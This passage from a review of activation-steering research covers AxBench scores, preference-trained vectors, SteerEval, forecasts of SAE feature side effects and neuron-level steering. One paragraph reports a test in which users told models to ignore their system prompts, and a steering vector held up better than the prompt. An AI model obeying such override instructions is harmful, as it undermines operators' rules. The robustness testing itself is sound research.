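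For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 example answers that contain it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary answers for contrast. The steering and fine-tuning methods learned from these examples. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt telling the model to mention the concept even where it seemed out of place. The researchers tried each steering method at 14 strengths, picked the best strength for each concept on five instructions, and tested it on five others.

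GPT-4o-mini then gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The total is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, the total is zero. For example, Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma-2-9B with a "China" feature and asked it what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model wrote a guide to Beijing. The answer got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so its total was 0, although the ordinary average is 1. With an "alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. That answer scored 2, 2 and 1, which gives $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. The total is therefore much lower when a vector makes the model ignore the question than when it only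 adds an irrelevant remark.

The table shows the average totals, with the two layers of each model combined.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
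| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Difference of means is the method used in CAA, except that here it averages activations over all tokens of the full answer instead of taking them from a single answer letter.

Prompting ranked first, but almost all of its lead over the trained methods comes from the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, LoReFT matched it. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it is also an internal intervention, because it leaves the weights unchanged and edits activations while the model processes the prompt. On this benchmark, interventions trained for the task by gradient descent did considerably better than averaged vectors and SAE features, which scored poorly.

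It also confirms that a direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at producing it. A linear classifier trained to detect the concept scored 0.94 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but its direction scored only 0.10 for steering.

The prompting result has held up. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the baseline on Gemma-2-9B with newly generated prompts, averaging 93 tokens, and got a score of 1.079. The comparison with fine-tuning is less settled. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that most studies compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning scores also vary a lot. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA scored 0.914 on AxBench concepts with Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.64 in the original benchmark. The newer test used shorter answers and different instructions, so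 the two scores aren't directly comparable. In the same test, a trained intervention called a shift adapter scored 0.867, slightly but clearly below LoRA.

### Choosing SAE features with labelled data

SAE features performed poorly even though the benchmark takes its concepts from SAE labels. This may be because the labels are poor. A language model wrote them, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. If a feature labelled "apple trees" actually represents something else, steering with it will fail because the label is wrong.

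Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation in their May 2026 reply. They replaced the automatic labels with tags, such as "baseball" on the sports forum, that users had given their own posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which each feature was active. A feature matched a tag if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They kept the 50 best matches from each forum and steered Gemma-2-9B with those features.

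On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA did on this model in AxBench (roughly 0.6). The SAE features in AxBench scored between 0.14 and 0.19. Prompting still scored higher, but most of the gap in the concept score disappeared, so the remaining difference must come mainly from relevance and fluency. That fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of feature steering as controlled damage to the model.

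The improvement is large, and better labels and better choices of feature probably explain most of it. The chosen features steered better than random ones even under their old automatic labels. The reply describes setting a separate strength for each feature as a change from AxBench, but the AxBench paper also reports choosing the strength separately for each concept. The difference is that each choice in the reply was based on 15 instructions instead of five, which makes a lucky pick less likely. The way of applying the features doesn't explain the gain either, because Jørgensen and Hansen clamped them, and clamping did worse than addition in AxBench.

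The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts and nobody trained it on the new tags. Prompting also did better with the tags than with the old labels, possibly because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might well have improved for the same reason.

Because the experiment kept only the best matches, it shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well, which was its main aim. Someone with a particular target in mind may not find a good feature for it. They would also need labelled examples to look for one, which removes the main convenience of an SAE over an averaged vector. Jørgensen and Hansen also could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well using this method with the SAEs available for it.

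Some of the zeros are the judge's mistakes. With a "Spain" feature, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it no points for the concept. Errors like this lower every method's scores, but perhaps prompting's less than others, because a prompted model usually names the concept outright, which is easier for a judge to detect.

### Vectors trained on preferences

If averaged vectors do badly and trained ones do better, improving the training is an obvious next step. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, who include several of the people behind AxBench, introduced a method called RePS (reference-free preference steering). It needs pairs of answers to the same instruction $x$: an answer $y^c$ that contains the concept and an ordinary answer $y$. With the vector added to the model, RePS compares how likely the two answers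 are:

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens, $|y^c|$ or $|y|$, keeps the longer answer from being penalised for its length. The factor $\beta$ is at least 1 and gives more weight to $y^c$ when the unsteered model assigns it a low probability. Gradient descent adjusts the vector to make $\Delta$ larger. A second term removes the vector's direction from the activations and trains the model to prefer the ordinary answer. Training also uses randomly chosen strengths so that the vector works at more than one setting.

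An earlier preference method penalised the steered model for straying from the original one. RePS is called "reference-free" because it drops that penalty. Wu and colleagues argue that the penalty makes little sense for steering, because the steered model is supposed to write things the original would not, such as an answer about programming that brings up the Golden Gate Bridge.

| | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
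|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| LoRA trained with RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 |

A single trained vector outperformed prompting at one of the two layers on the 2-billion-parameter model. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it came fairly close to prompting at layer 20 but fell well short at layer 31. Prompting also did better on the two larger Gemma models in the study.

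Much of the progress comes from better tuning rather than from preferences. In AxBench, a vector trained simply to make the concept answers more likely scored 0.07 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B. Wu and colleagues trained a vector on the same objective, but used random steering strengths during training and searched thoroughly for good settings, and it scored 0.66. A method's place in an AxBench ranking therefore depends heavily on how well it was tuned.

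Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas a standard steering vector applies the same strength at every token. Their method learns a direction and a rule that sets the strength at each token, and they report that it compares favourably with prompting on AxBench.

AxBench scores only relevance and fluency, so it can't show whether such gains make the model worse at other tasks, such as arithmetic. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, and compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the two Gemma-2 models. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompting baseline without also causing more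 side effects overall. On the 9B model, one version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but lowered the other measures by a normalised average of 0.12.

This is the best available evidence that prompting still offers the better trade-off overall, although that depends on how one weighs a loss in mathematics against, say, a change in bias. Yang and colleagues also applied all single-layer methods at layer 20. In AxBench, difference of means did noticeably better at layer 10 of the smaller model, so fixing the layer may have disadvantaged some simple methods.

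### Is prompting an unfair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem to have an advantage over steering, since the models were trained to follow instructions. Developers worked hard to make requests like "mention baseball in your answer" work, but nobody trained Gemma to respond sensibly to a vector added to its residual stream.

The right baseline for steering depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher who wants to know whether an SAE feature really represents baseball learns little from finding that a prompt works better. Testing whether amplifying the feature makes the model write about baseball is more useful, and a random feature would be a fairer comparison. For someone who wants to control a model, the question is whether steering gives better control than existing methods. Prompting is then the right baseline, even if its advantage comes from instruction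 training, because that training has already been done and its benefits are available.

The benchmarks also favour steering in some ways. For each concept, AxBench tried 14 steering strengths and kept the best, but it tried only one prompt and didn't revise it. A person who rewrites a prompt after seeing it fail would probably do better than this baseline. Both methods relied on GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the prompts and the examples used to train the steering vectors.

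The objection would have more force for a model that had never had instruction training, or in a setting where users attack the instructions. Wu and colleagues tested the second case. They compared two ways of making models avoid certain content, a system prompt and a steering vector applied in reverse. With cooperative users the prompt was better, scoring 1.45 on Gemma-2-9B against 1.10 for the RePS vector at layer 20. In a separate test with 20 explicit rules and users who told the model to ignore its system prompt, the prompt scored 0.56 and the vector 0.95. The prompt did even worse in the larger Gemma 3 models, which Wu and colleagues attribute to those models being better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Steering therefore has an advantage in reliability against hostile users when the goal is to suppress behaviour. Wu and colleagues did not run the attack test on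 producing behaviour.

### From a general trait to an exact wording

AxBench mixes broad and narrow concepts without sorting them, so it can't show whether steering still works when targets are more exact. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark designed to test this. Its targets have three levels: what to express, how to express it, and specific wording that must appear in the answer.

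| Domain | General trait | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | Autonomy | Present decisions as one's own choice | Include "self-authored" |
| Sentiment | High enthusiasm | Use celebratory emphasis | Include "hooray" |
| Language features | Redundancy | Paraphrase each point immediately | Include "(i.e.," |

Each domain has eight targets per level, and each target has 70 questions for training, five for choosing the strength and 30 for the final test. A language model wrote two answers to every question, one that meets the target and one that does the opposite, worded as similarly as possible. It also rewrote the questions so they would not hint at the target. The researchers added a fourth domain, patterns of reasoning, with targets such as drawing conclusions only from stated premises.

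Xu and colleagues steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each at a single layer. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers as in AxBench, but on a scale from 0 to 4. The figures below are harmonic-mean scores averaged over all four domains, and the prompts contain no worked examples.

| Model | Method | General trait | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompting | 2.99 | 3.29 | 3.14 |
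| Gemma-2-9B | Difference of means | 2.76 | 2.55 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | RePS | 2.94 | 2.52 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompting | 2.88 | 2.98 | 3.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Difference of means | 2.50 | 2.46 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RePS | 2.55 | 2.41 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompting | 2.99 | 3.17 | 2.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Difference of means | 2.38 | 2.44 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RePS | 2.70 | 2.58 | 0.87 |

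For general traits, steering is competitive. On Gemma, difference of means even beat this kind of prompt for personality (3.10 to 2.99) and language features (2.98 to 2.72). It did much worse on reasoning patterns (2.04 to 3.08), which lowered its average. The vectors' scores fall only slightly when the target is a manner of expression rather than a trait, but they collapse in all three models when the target is exact wording.

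The score of 0.07 was close to the unsteered Gemma's 0.05 on the same targets. The steered answers remained relevant and fluent, but the vector had no visible effect on them. For 25 of the 32 exact-wording targets, the search for the best strength settled on 1, the lowest value it ever chose. If no strength produces the required wording, every setting scores about zero, and raising the strength doesn't improve the score. Five questions are also very few for choosing a strength. But bad luck in the search can't fully explain the result, because when Xu and colleagues raised the strength in a separate test, the concept score often stayed low even as the answers deteriorated.

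The judge is unlikely to be the cause either. It is easier to check whether an answer contains "hooray" than whether it is enthusiastic, and the judge's scores for a sample of 432 answers matched human scores most closely on exact wording, with a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.81 for general traits.

A plausible reason for the failure is that a required word has to appear once, in a suitable place, while a constant vector pushes at every token. A constant push suits enthusiasm, which can colour a whole answer. To produce one "hooray", the model needs a strong push at one moment and almost none afterwards, which resembles the uneven pattern that Heyman and Vandeputte observed with prompts. Averaging adds to the problem because a one-word difference nearly vanishes in a mean over many tokens. The RePS result of 1.72 on Gemma shows that a single vector can still do the task, but its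 answers were less fluent, averaging 3.0 for fluency on these targets compared with 3.7 for the prompted answers.

Prompting scored poorly only on the exact wording of language features in Llama, at 2.10. Three worked examples in the prompt raised this score to 3.15. Adding more examples usually helped little further, and sometimes made results for exact wording worse.

Prompting is therefore the better way to get a particular phrase from one of these models. The evidence for this is strong for averaged vectors and fairly strong for RePS, and it agrees with Fan and colleagues' finding that surface features such as emojis were the hardest targets to steer. Steering works less well here when the target is more precise, despite its reputation for fine control.

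The same results provide very little evidence about precise interventions. SteerEval's vectors act on one direction at one layer at all three levels, so the intervention stays equally narrow while the target becomes more exact. On Gemma, replacing difference of means with RePS raises the score for exact wording from 0.07 to 1.72, but the intervention is still one direction at the same layer, so narrowness can't explain the first vector's low score. The benchmark also doesn't include anything smaller, such as a single SAE feature or a single dimension, so it doesn't show whether a finer intervention would do better or worse.

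The main results also don't show the effect of adjusting strength, because they report each vector only at its best setting. In the separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, increasing the strength generally raised the concept score, but past a certain point it lowered relevance and fluency. The pattern was clearest for general traits. Yang and colleagues note that prompts have no explicit setting for strength, so a vector could still be better for someone who wants slightly more concise answers and has no particular words in mind.

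### What an average leaves out

All these benchmarks rank methods by average score, which can hide failures just as the averages in earlier tests could hide reversed inputs. AxBench's scoring rule does allow a rough estimate of how often a method fails. Any answer that avoids a zero has a total between 1 and 2, so an average of $\bar{S}$ limits the share $p$ of answers that scored above zero:

$$\frac{\bar{S}}{2} \le p \le \min(\bar{S}, 1)$$

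At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, difference of means averaged 0.322, which means that between 16% and 32% of its answers scored above zero and the rest failed outright. Prompting averaged 1.075, so at least 54% of its answers, and possibly all of them, succeeded to some degree. These averages show that difference of means is unreliable on this task, but they don't establish that prompting is reliable, because up to 46% of its answers could have scored zero.

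These scores also don't count reversed inputs. Counting them would require comparing each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same instruction, and AxBench reports only the score a method reaches. Five test answers per concept are also too few to show much about any one vector. A vector that works 70% of the time would succeed on all five about one time in six.

Yang and colleagues come closer to testing consistency by changing the language of the instructions from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. The concept often still appeared, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent. Their results are averages too. Xu and colleagues have 30 test answers per target, enough to estimate roughly how often each method fails on that target, but they publish only the mean for each group of eight targets.

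## Experiments on single internal features

Benchmarks like AxBench score a single SAE feature by whether its concept appears in the answer. They don't measure whether the feature has the same effect in every context, or what else it changes inside the model. A precise intervention is supposed to have consistent effects and few side effects, so researchers have also tested features, and more recently neurons, one at a time.

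### Refusal and social bias

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien and colleagues amplified features connected with refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The steered model got better at refusing harmful requests but did worse on tests of abilities unrelated to refusal.

Anthropic's case study of social bias used the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet. Moderate adjustments to features changed the model's answers on bias tests with little loss of general ability, but larger adjustments damaged that ability. The labels did not always predict a feature's effects, since a feature labelled for one kind of bias sometimes shifted another.

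Later work lowered expectations of the benefit. Simple baselines beat SAE features in Wu and colleagues' comparison, and the better scores that Jørgensen and Hansen reported depended on using labelled data to choose features. The 2024 studies found side effects by steering features and then measuring the results, which is slow when a dictionary holds tens of thousands of features. Knowing in advance which features can be steered without side effects would be far more useful. Evan Duan's *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (June 2026) tests whether this is possible. It cites the refusal study as a reason to measure side effects.

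### Scoring a feature's effect

Duan took 300 SAE features from each of GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan tested each feature on 48-token passages from an encyclopedia corpus, including passages that activated it strongly, passages that activated it barely or not at all, and random passages. At the last token of each passage, Duan added the feature's decoder vector once, at a strength of 1, and recorded the changes in the next-token logits and in the activities of other SAE features a few layers later.

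The stability score measures whether the logits move in the same direction each time. It applies the calculation behind directional agreement to the effects of steering instead of the training pairs. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the logits in context $i$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the average change over $n$ contexts, then

$$S_{\text{signed}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta), \qquad S_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)\rvert .$$

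The collateral score is the number of later features whose activity changes by more than 0.05, averaged over contexts and divided by the average length of $\Delta_i$. A lower score means fewer disturbed features for the same amount of effect.

Suppose there are only two words in the vocabulary and three contexts.

| | Changes in the two logits | Average change | Signed stability | Absolute stability |
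|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | (4, 3), (4, −3), (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Feature B | (4, 0), (4, 0), (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.33 | 1.00 |

If A disturbs 10 other features on average, its collateral score is 10 divided by 4.67, or 2.1. If B disturbs 5, its score is 5 divided by 3.33, or 1.5. B therefore scores better than A on collateral and perfectly on absolute stability, even though it pushes the third context the wrong way. Duan used the absolute version as the main stability score when testing whether forecasts can select good features. That version is high when effects lie along one line, even in opposite directions, so it can't detect inputs where the effect is reversed.

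The collateral score has a different weakness. It measures how widely an effect spreads, which is only a proxy for unwanted change. A feature for France, for example, should raise the activity of a later feature for Paris, but this increase still counts as a disturbance.

### Forecasting stability and collateral

Duan calculated up to 22 statistics for each feature without steering anything, and left out measures of how strongly the feature normally activates. One was crowding, the average cosine between a feature's decoder vector and its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Another was the direct-logit footprint, the effect the decoder vector would have on the logits if it skipped the remaining layers. Others described the lengths of the feature's vectors, how often it fires, and which features fire alongside it. Duan then trained a simple linear model to predict the scores from these statistics,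 and tested it on features left out of training. The table gives rank correlations between the predicted and measured scores.

| Model | Signed stability | Number of features disturbed | Best single predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowding |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Direct-logit footprint |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Length of the encoder vector |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Direct-logit footprint |

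For bell-shaped data, correlations in this range mean that someone using these forecasts to choose between two features would pick the better one about 63% to 72% of the time. That is better than chance, and forecasts from firing frequency alone did much worse in every model. The forecasts are still not accurate enough to rely on for a particular feature.

The forecast partly reflects the size of a feature's effect. When Duan adjusted signed stability for effect size, intervention strength and the feature's normal activity, the correlation stayed at 0.56 in GPT-2 but fell to 0.37 in Llama and 0.24 in Gemma.

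The way each dictionary was built explains some of the disagreement over predictors. In the dictionaries for GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, all the decoder vectors have the same length, so length can't predict anything. In Llama's dictionary, the lengths vary by about a quarter. Duan added the vectors without rescaling them, so decoder length had a correlation of 0.73 with the strength of the intervention. Decoder length was also the best single predictor of signed stability in Llama. Crowding differs between dictionaries too, averaging 0.39 in GPT-2's and 0.18 in Gemma's, where features have fewer close neighbours to interfere with.

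Pythia's dictionary is nearly as crowded as GPT-2's, but geometry alone barely predicted how many features a push would disturb in Pythia (0.09), so crowding can't be the full explanation. The position of the push may matter more. In Pythia, only one layer remained between the steered point and the output, so the direct route to the logits probably accounted for much of the effect. This could also explain why stability differed so much between models.

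| Model | Layers left after the push | Absolute stability on fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| GPT-2-small | 4 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.21 to 0.22 |

These four cases can't show whether features become less reliable because the models are larger, because more layers remain after the steered one, or because the type of SAE differs. The number of remaining layers rises almost in step with model size, and each extra layer is another place where the context can change what the push does. Steering one model at several depths would be a first step toward separating these explanations.

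Gemma's signed stability was between 0.07 and 0.10, not far above the score of about $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.06, that 256 unrelated effects of equal length would get. That baseline is above zero because each effect is included in the average it is compared with. So the direction in which a typical Gemma feature moved the logits was close to unpredictable from one context to the next. Some of this may be numerical noise. By the stream lengths given earlier, a push of length one is only about a thousandth of Gemma's stream, and if the model ran in 16-bit arithmetic, rounding errors could be of a similar size.

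### Choosing features by their forecast

For the practical test, Duan ranked new features by their forecast, took 25 to 32 from each end of the ranking, and steered with them on fresh passages. The two groups had similar predicted effect sizes.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral, predicted clean | Collateral, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
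| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The clearest gains were in stability for GPT-2 and Pythia and in collateral for Llama, where the features predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer other features per unit of effect. GPT-2's collateral gain was smaller and was not statistically significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. Pythia's collateral difference and Llama's stability difference could easily be due to chance.

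Comparing the two ends of the ranking also overstates the method's benefit, because nobody would otherwise choose the features with the worst forecasts. Against the more realistic alternative of randomly chosen features, GPT-2's gain in stability shrinks from 0.071 to 0.032. In Gemma, random features had a collateral score of 0.434, practically the same as the 0.433 of the predicted-clean ones. Screening in Gemma would therefore help someone avoid the worst features, but not find better ones than random selection would.

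The choice of dictionary also affects the result. When Duan replaced Llama's SAEs with ones four times as wide, keeping the same model and layers, forecasts still beat the baselines. But the benefit of screening became less consistent, appeared in stability instead of collateral, and came only from forecasts based on the direct-logit footprint. The features a forecast selects as clean may therefore be clean in different ways depending on the dictionary, even for the same model.

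The largest difference between this study and practical steering is the strength of the intervention. In Llama, the average effect had a length of about 13 across roughly 128,000 vocabulary tokens. The typical change was therefore 0.04 per logit, enough to turn a 50% probability into 51%. Users would not notice so small a change, and Templeton and colleagues usually had to go beyond a feature's natural range to change behaviour at all. The first-order expansion should be most accurate at small strengths, so these conditions favour prediction in one respect.

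Duan varied the strength only in GPT-2, from 0.5 to 2. The predicted-clean features kept their stability advantage across this range, but their collateral score rose from 0.76 to 1.71 when the strength doubled from 0.5 to 1. If the effect also doubled, about four and a half times as many features must have crossed the 0.05 threshold. At a strength of 2, the predicted-clean features no longer had a significant advantage on this score. Forecasts of side effects made at a strength with barely visible effects may therefore be of little use at the strengths people use.

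### Whether features recur between training runs

Training an SAE twice on the same data can produce two different dictionaries of features. If the "flattery" feature appears in only one of them, it is at least partly an accident of training. Anyone who tests the feature's side effects also has to keep using the SAE it came from.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M's third layer from three random starting points to measure how many features recurred. They counted a feature as shared if both its encoder and its decoder vector had a match in the other runs with a cosine above 0.7. With ordinary training, fewer than 2% of the live features were shared. Penalising large weights during training, in addition to the usual limit on the number of active features, raised the shared fraction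 to about 35%.

Most of this increase comes from a smaller dictionary. The penalty switched off roughly nine in ten features, leaving 1,699 alive instead of 16,384 at the sparsity setting used for the steering test. About 35% of those are shared, or around 600 features, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. The number of features that recur seems to have roughly doubled, while most of the unstable ones disappeared. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with a smaller dictionary would learn similar features, but they didn't run that comparison. This may not matter much for steering, since a short list of mostly reproducible features is easier to work with than a long list of features that mostly don't recur.

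They also tested whether the features could steer the model's text. From each SAE they drew 300 live features at random, had a language model write an explanation of each, and steered with the explained features on three prompts at a strength of 5. GPT-5.1 judged whether the steered text was closer to the explained concept than the unsteered text was. Steering succeeded in 6.3% of trials (57 of 900) with the ordinary SAE and 13.0% (72 of 555) with the penalised one.

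The denominators differ because, as Jedryszek and Crook report, 115 of the 300 penalised features never received a valid explanation, while all the ordinary ones did. Someone who picks a live feature at random doesn't know whether it will have a usable explanation. If the unexplained features count as failures, the success rate for the penalised SAE is 72 of 900, or 8.0%, and the improvement over 6.3% is small enough to be due to chance. Dropping features that have no explanation is reasonable in practice, but the success rate doubles only if they are dropped.

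Either way, steering with a randomly chosen feature failed in at least 87% of trials. How well an explanation predicted a feature's activity was only weakly correlated with whether the feature would steer (0.06 for the ordinary SAE and 0.14 for the penalised one).

These success rates are surprising because Pythia-70M's features had the most stable effects in Duan's results. The two studies used different SAEs, layers and strengths, which may account for some of the difference. Both results can also be true, since a feature can move the logits the same way in almost every context without making the text resemble its label, which is a separate guess about what the effect is.

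### The case for neurons

If dictionaries vary from run to run, one way out is to use units that the model already has. Each layer of a transformer contains a block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, made up of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, its activation $a_n$, and adds that number times a fixed output vector $w_n$ back to the stream:

$$h' = h + \sum_n a_n(h)\,w_n$$

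The objection to treating single coordinates of the residual stream as natural units does not apply to neurons, because the MLP applies a non-linear function to each neuron's input separately. Rotating the neurons into new combinations would therefore change what the model computes.

Researchers nevertheless moved away from neurons because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argued that this impression came largely from weak tools and older architectures. The essay treats each neuron as having two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages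 depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

In November, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic studied both what makes neurons fire and what neurons contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. In one of their examples, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and adds the token "John" in both cases.

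This neuron also shows how steering could go wrong. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. The neuron promotes the name only when its activation is negative, so increasing the activation would make the model less likely to produce "John".

In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as steering vectors in models with published weights. They describe a neuron as a context-gated steering vector, because the model adds more or less of the neuron's output vector $w_n$ depending on the context. To steer, they added $w_n$ like any other vector. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and a readout of what their output vectors promote. The chosen vectors steered about as well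 as trained methods, without any training or labelled examples.

That is the best result so far for control through a single existing unit. How impressive it is depends on which trained method it is compared with, since such methods differed widely on AxBench. Adding a neuron's output vector at every token also removes the gating that makes the neuron selective in normal use. The vector is then one fixed direction, and its effect can again vary with the context. Even a single direction can have several effects, as Hewitt's vector did when it steered for four different tasks at four strengths.

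Good descriptions do not settle this either. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, calls neurons predictable in the sense that a description can predict when a neuron will fire. Someone steering the model needs to predict what happens when a neuron is made to fire at a time or strength that it never would on its own.

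### Clamping and pushing single neurons

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (August 2026) looked for the MLP neurons that responded most selectively to concepts such as Paris, then clamped one of them to a chosen activation. The output deteriorated and the concept did not appear. But a direction averaged over sentences about Paris steered a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower while the text stayed fluent.

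The disagreement with Shone and Dunlap more likely comes from how the neurons were selected. The August study chose neurons by what makes them fire, whereas Shone and Dunlap also considered what the neurons add to the stream. For the "John" neuron, these correspond to different concepts. Earlier steering studies also found directions that detected a concept well but were poor at producing it. The method of intervention can't by itself explain the disagreement, because clamping a neuron at $c$ adds $(c - a_n)\,w_n$ to the stream, which is a push along the same output vector that Shone and Dunlap used.

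Some of the August study's neurons may not have been good detectors either. In a representative model, the discriminability index was about 6 on the data used to pick them, which means the neurons' responses to the concept and to everything else had almost no overlap. On new data the index fell to about 2, and for several concepts the chosen neuron did worse than the baseline for made-up concepts. The study describes the failed clamping qualitatively, so the evidence against single neurons is about as weak as the evidence for them. Testing both selection rules on one model at equal relative strength would show which explanation is right.

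A much larger but cruder experiment gives some idea of what single neurons do. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection, records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" with each of its 442,368 MLP neurons turned up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was turned up. A similar number of replies went off topic.

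The pushes were very large. The experimenters first used a relative strength of 1.25, and if the reply was incoherent they retried at 1, 0.75 and then 0.5. They needed about a million retries, with at most three per push, so at least 38% of the pushes produced incoherent text at 1.25. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies also changed when the experimenters changed only how they batched the prompts, although 536 of 580 clear personas persisted. The experiment has no comparison with random vectors of the same length, some of which might produce similar results. It therefore shows that a push along one neuron's output can transform an answer, but not that the result has much to do with the neuron's normal function.

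Small groups of neurons may be a better unit of control. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement. When a question required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons encoded each step, and steering them changed the answer. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these relate to the fact in a way a person can understand.

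Small models may need a larger share of their neurons for each prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons must stay active on each token to leave a model's predictions almost unchanged, across 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%, although that was about twenty times as many neurons. When more than a third of the neurons contribute to a typical prediction, changing one of them will usually have little effect unless its activation is pushed far outside its normal range.

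## Comparisons across models and model sizes

Most of the studies so far steered between one and four models. If their results also hold for other models, a reader can rely on them without repeating the experiments. A reader who can choose a model would also want to know whether small ones are easier to control.

### Three methods on up to 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt to repeat published steering results on new models. It tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier papers had tested each method on only a few models.

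One of the methods, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It adds no vector. It applies the model's output layer to an earlier layer's state as well as to the final one, and favours words whose probability rose in between:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log\frac{q_{\text{final}}(x)}{q_{\text{early}}(x)}$$

Suppose a false answer's probability rises from 0.30 at the earlier layer to 0.40 at the final layer, while the true answer's rises from 0.05 to 0.30. The model would normally give the false answer, but DoLa picks the true one because its probability grew sixfold and the false answer's grew by a third.

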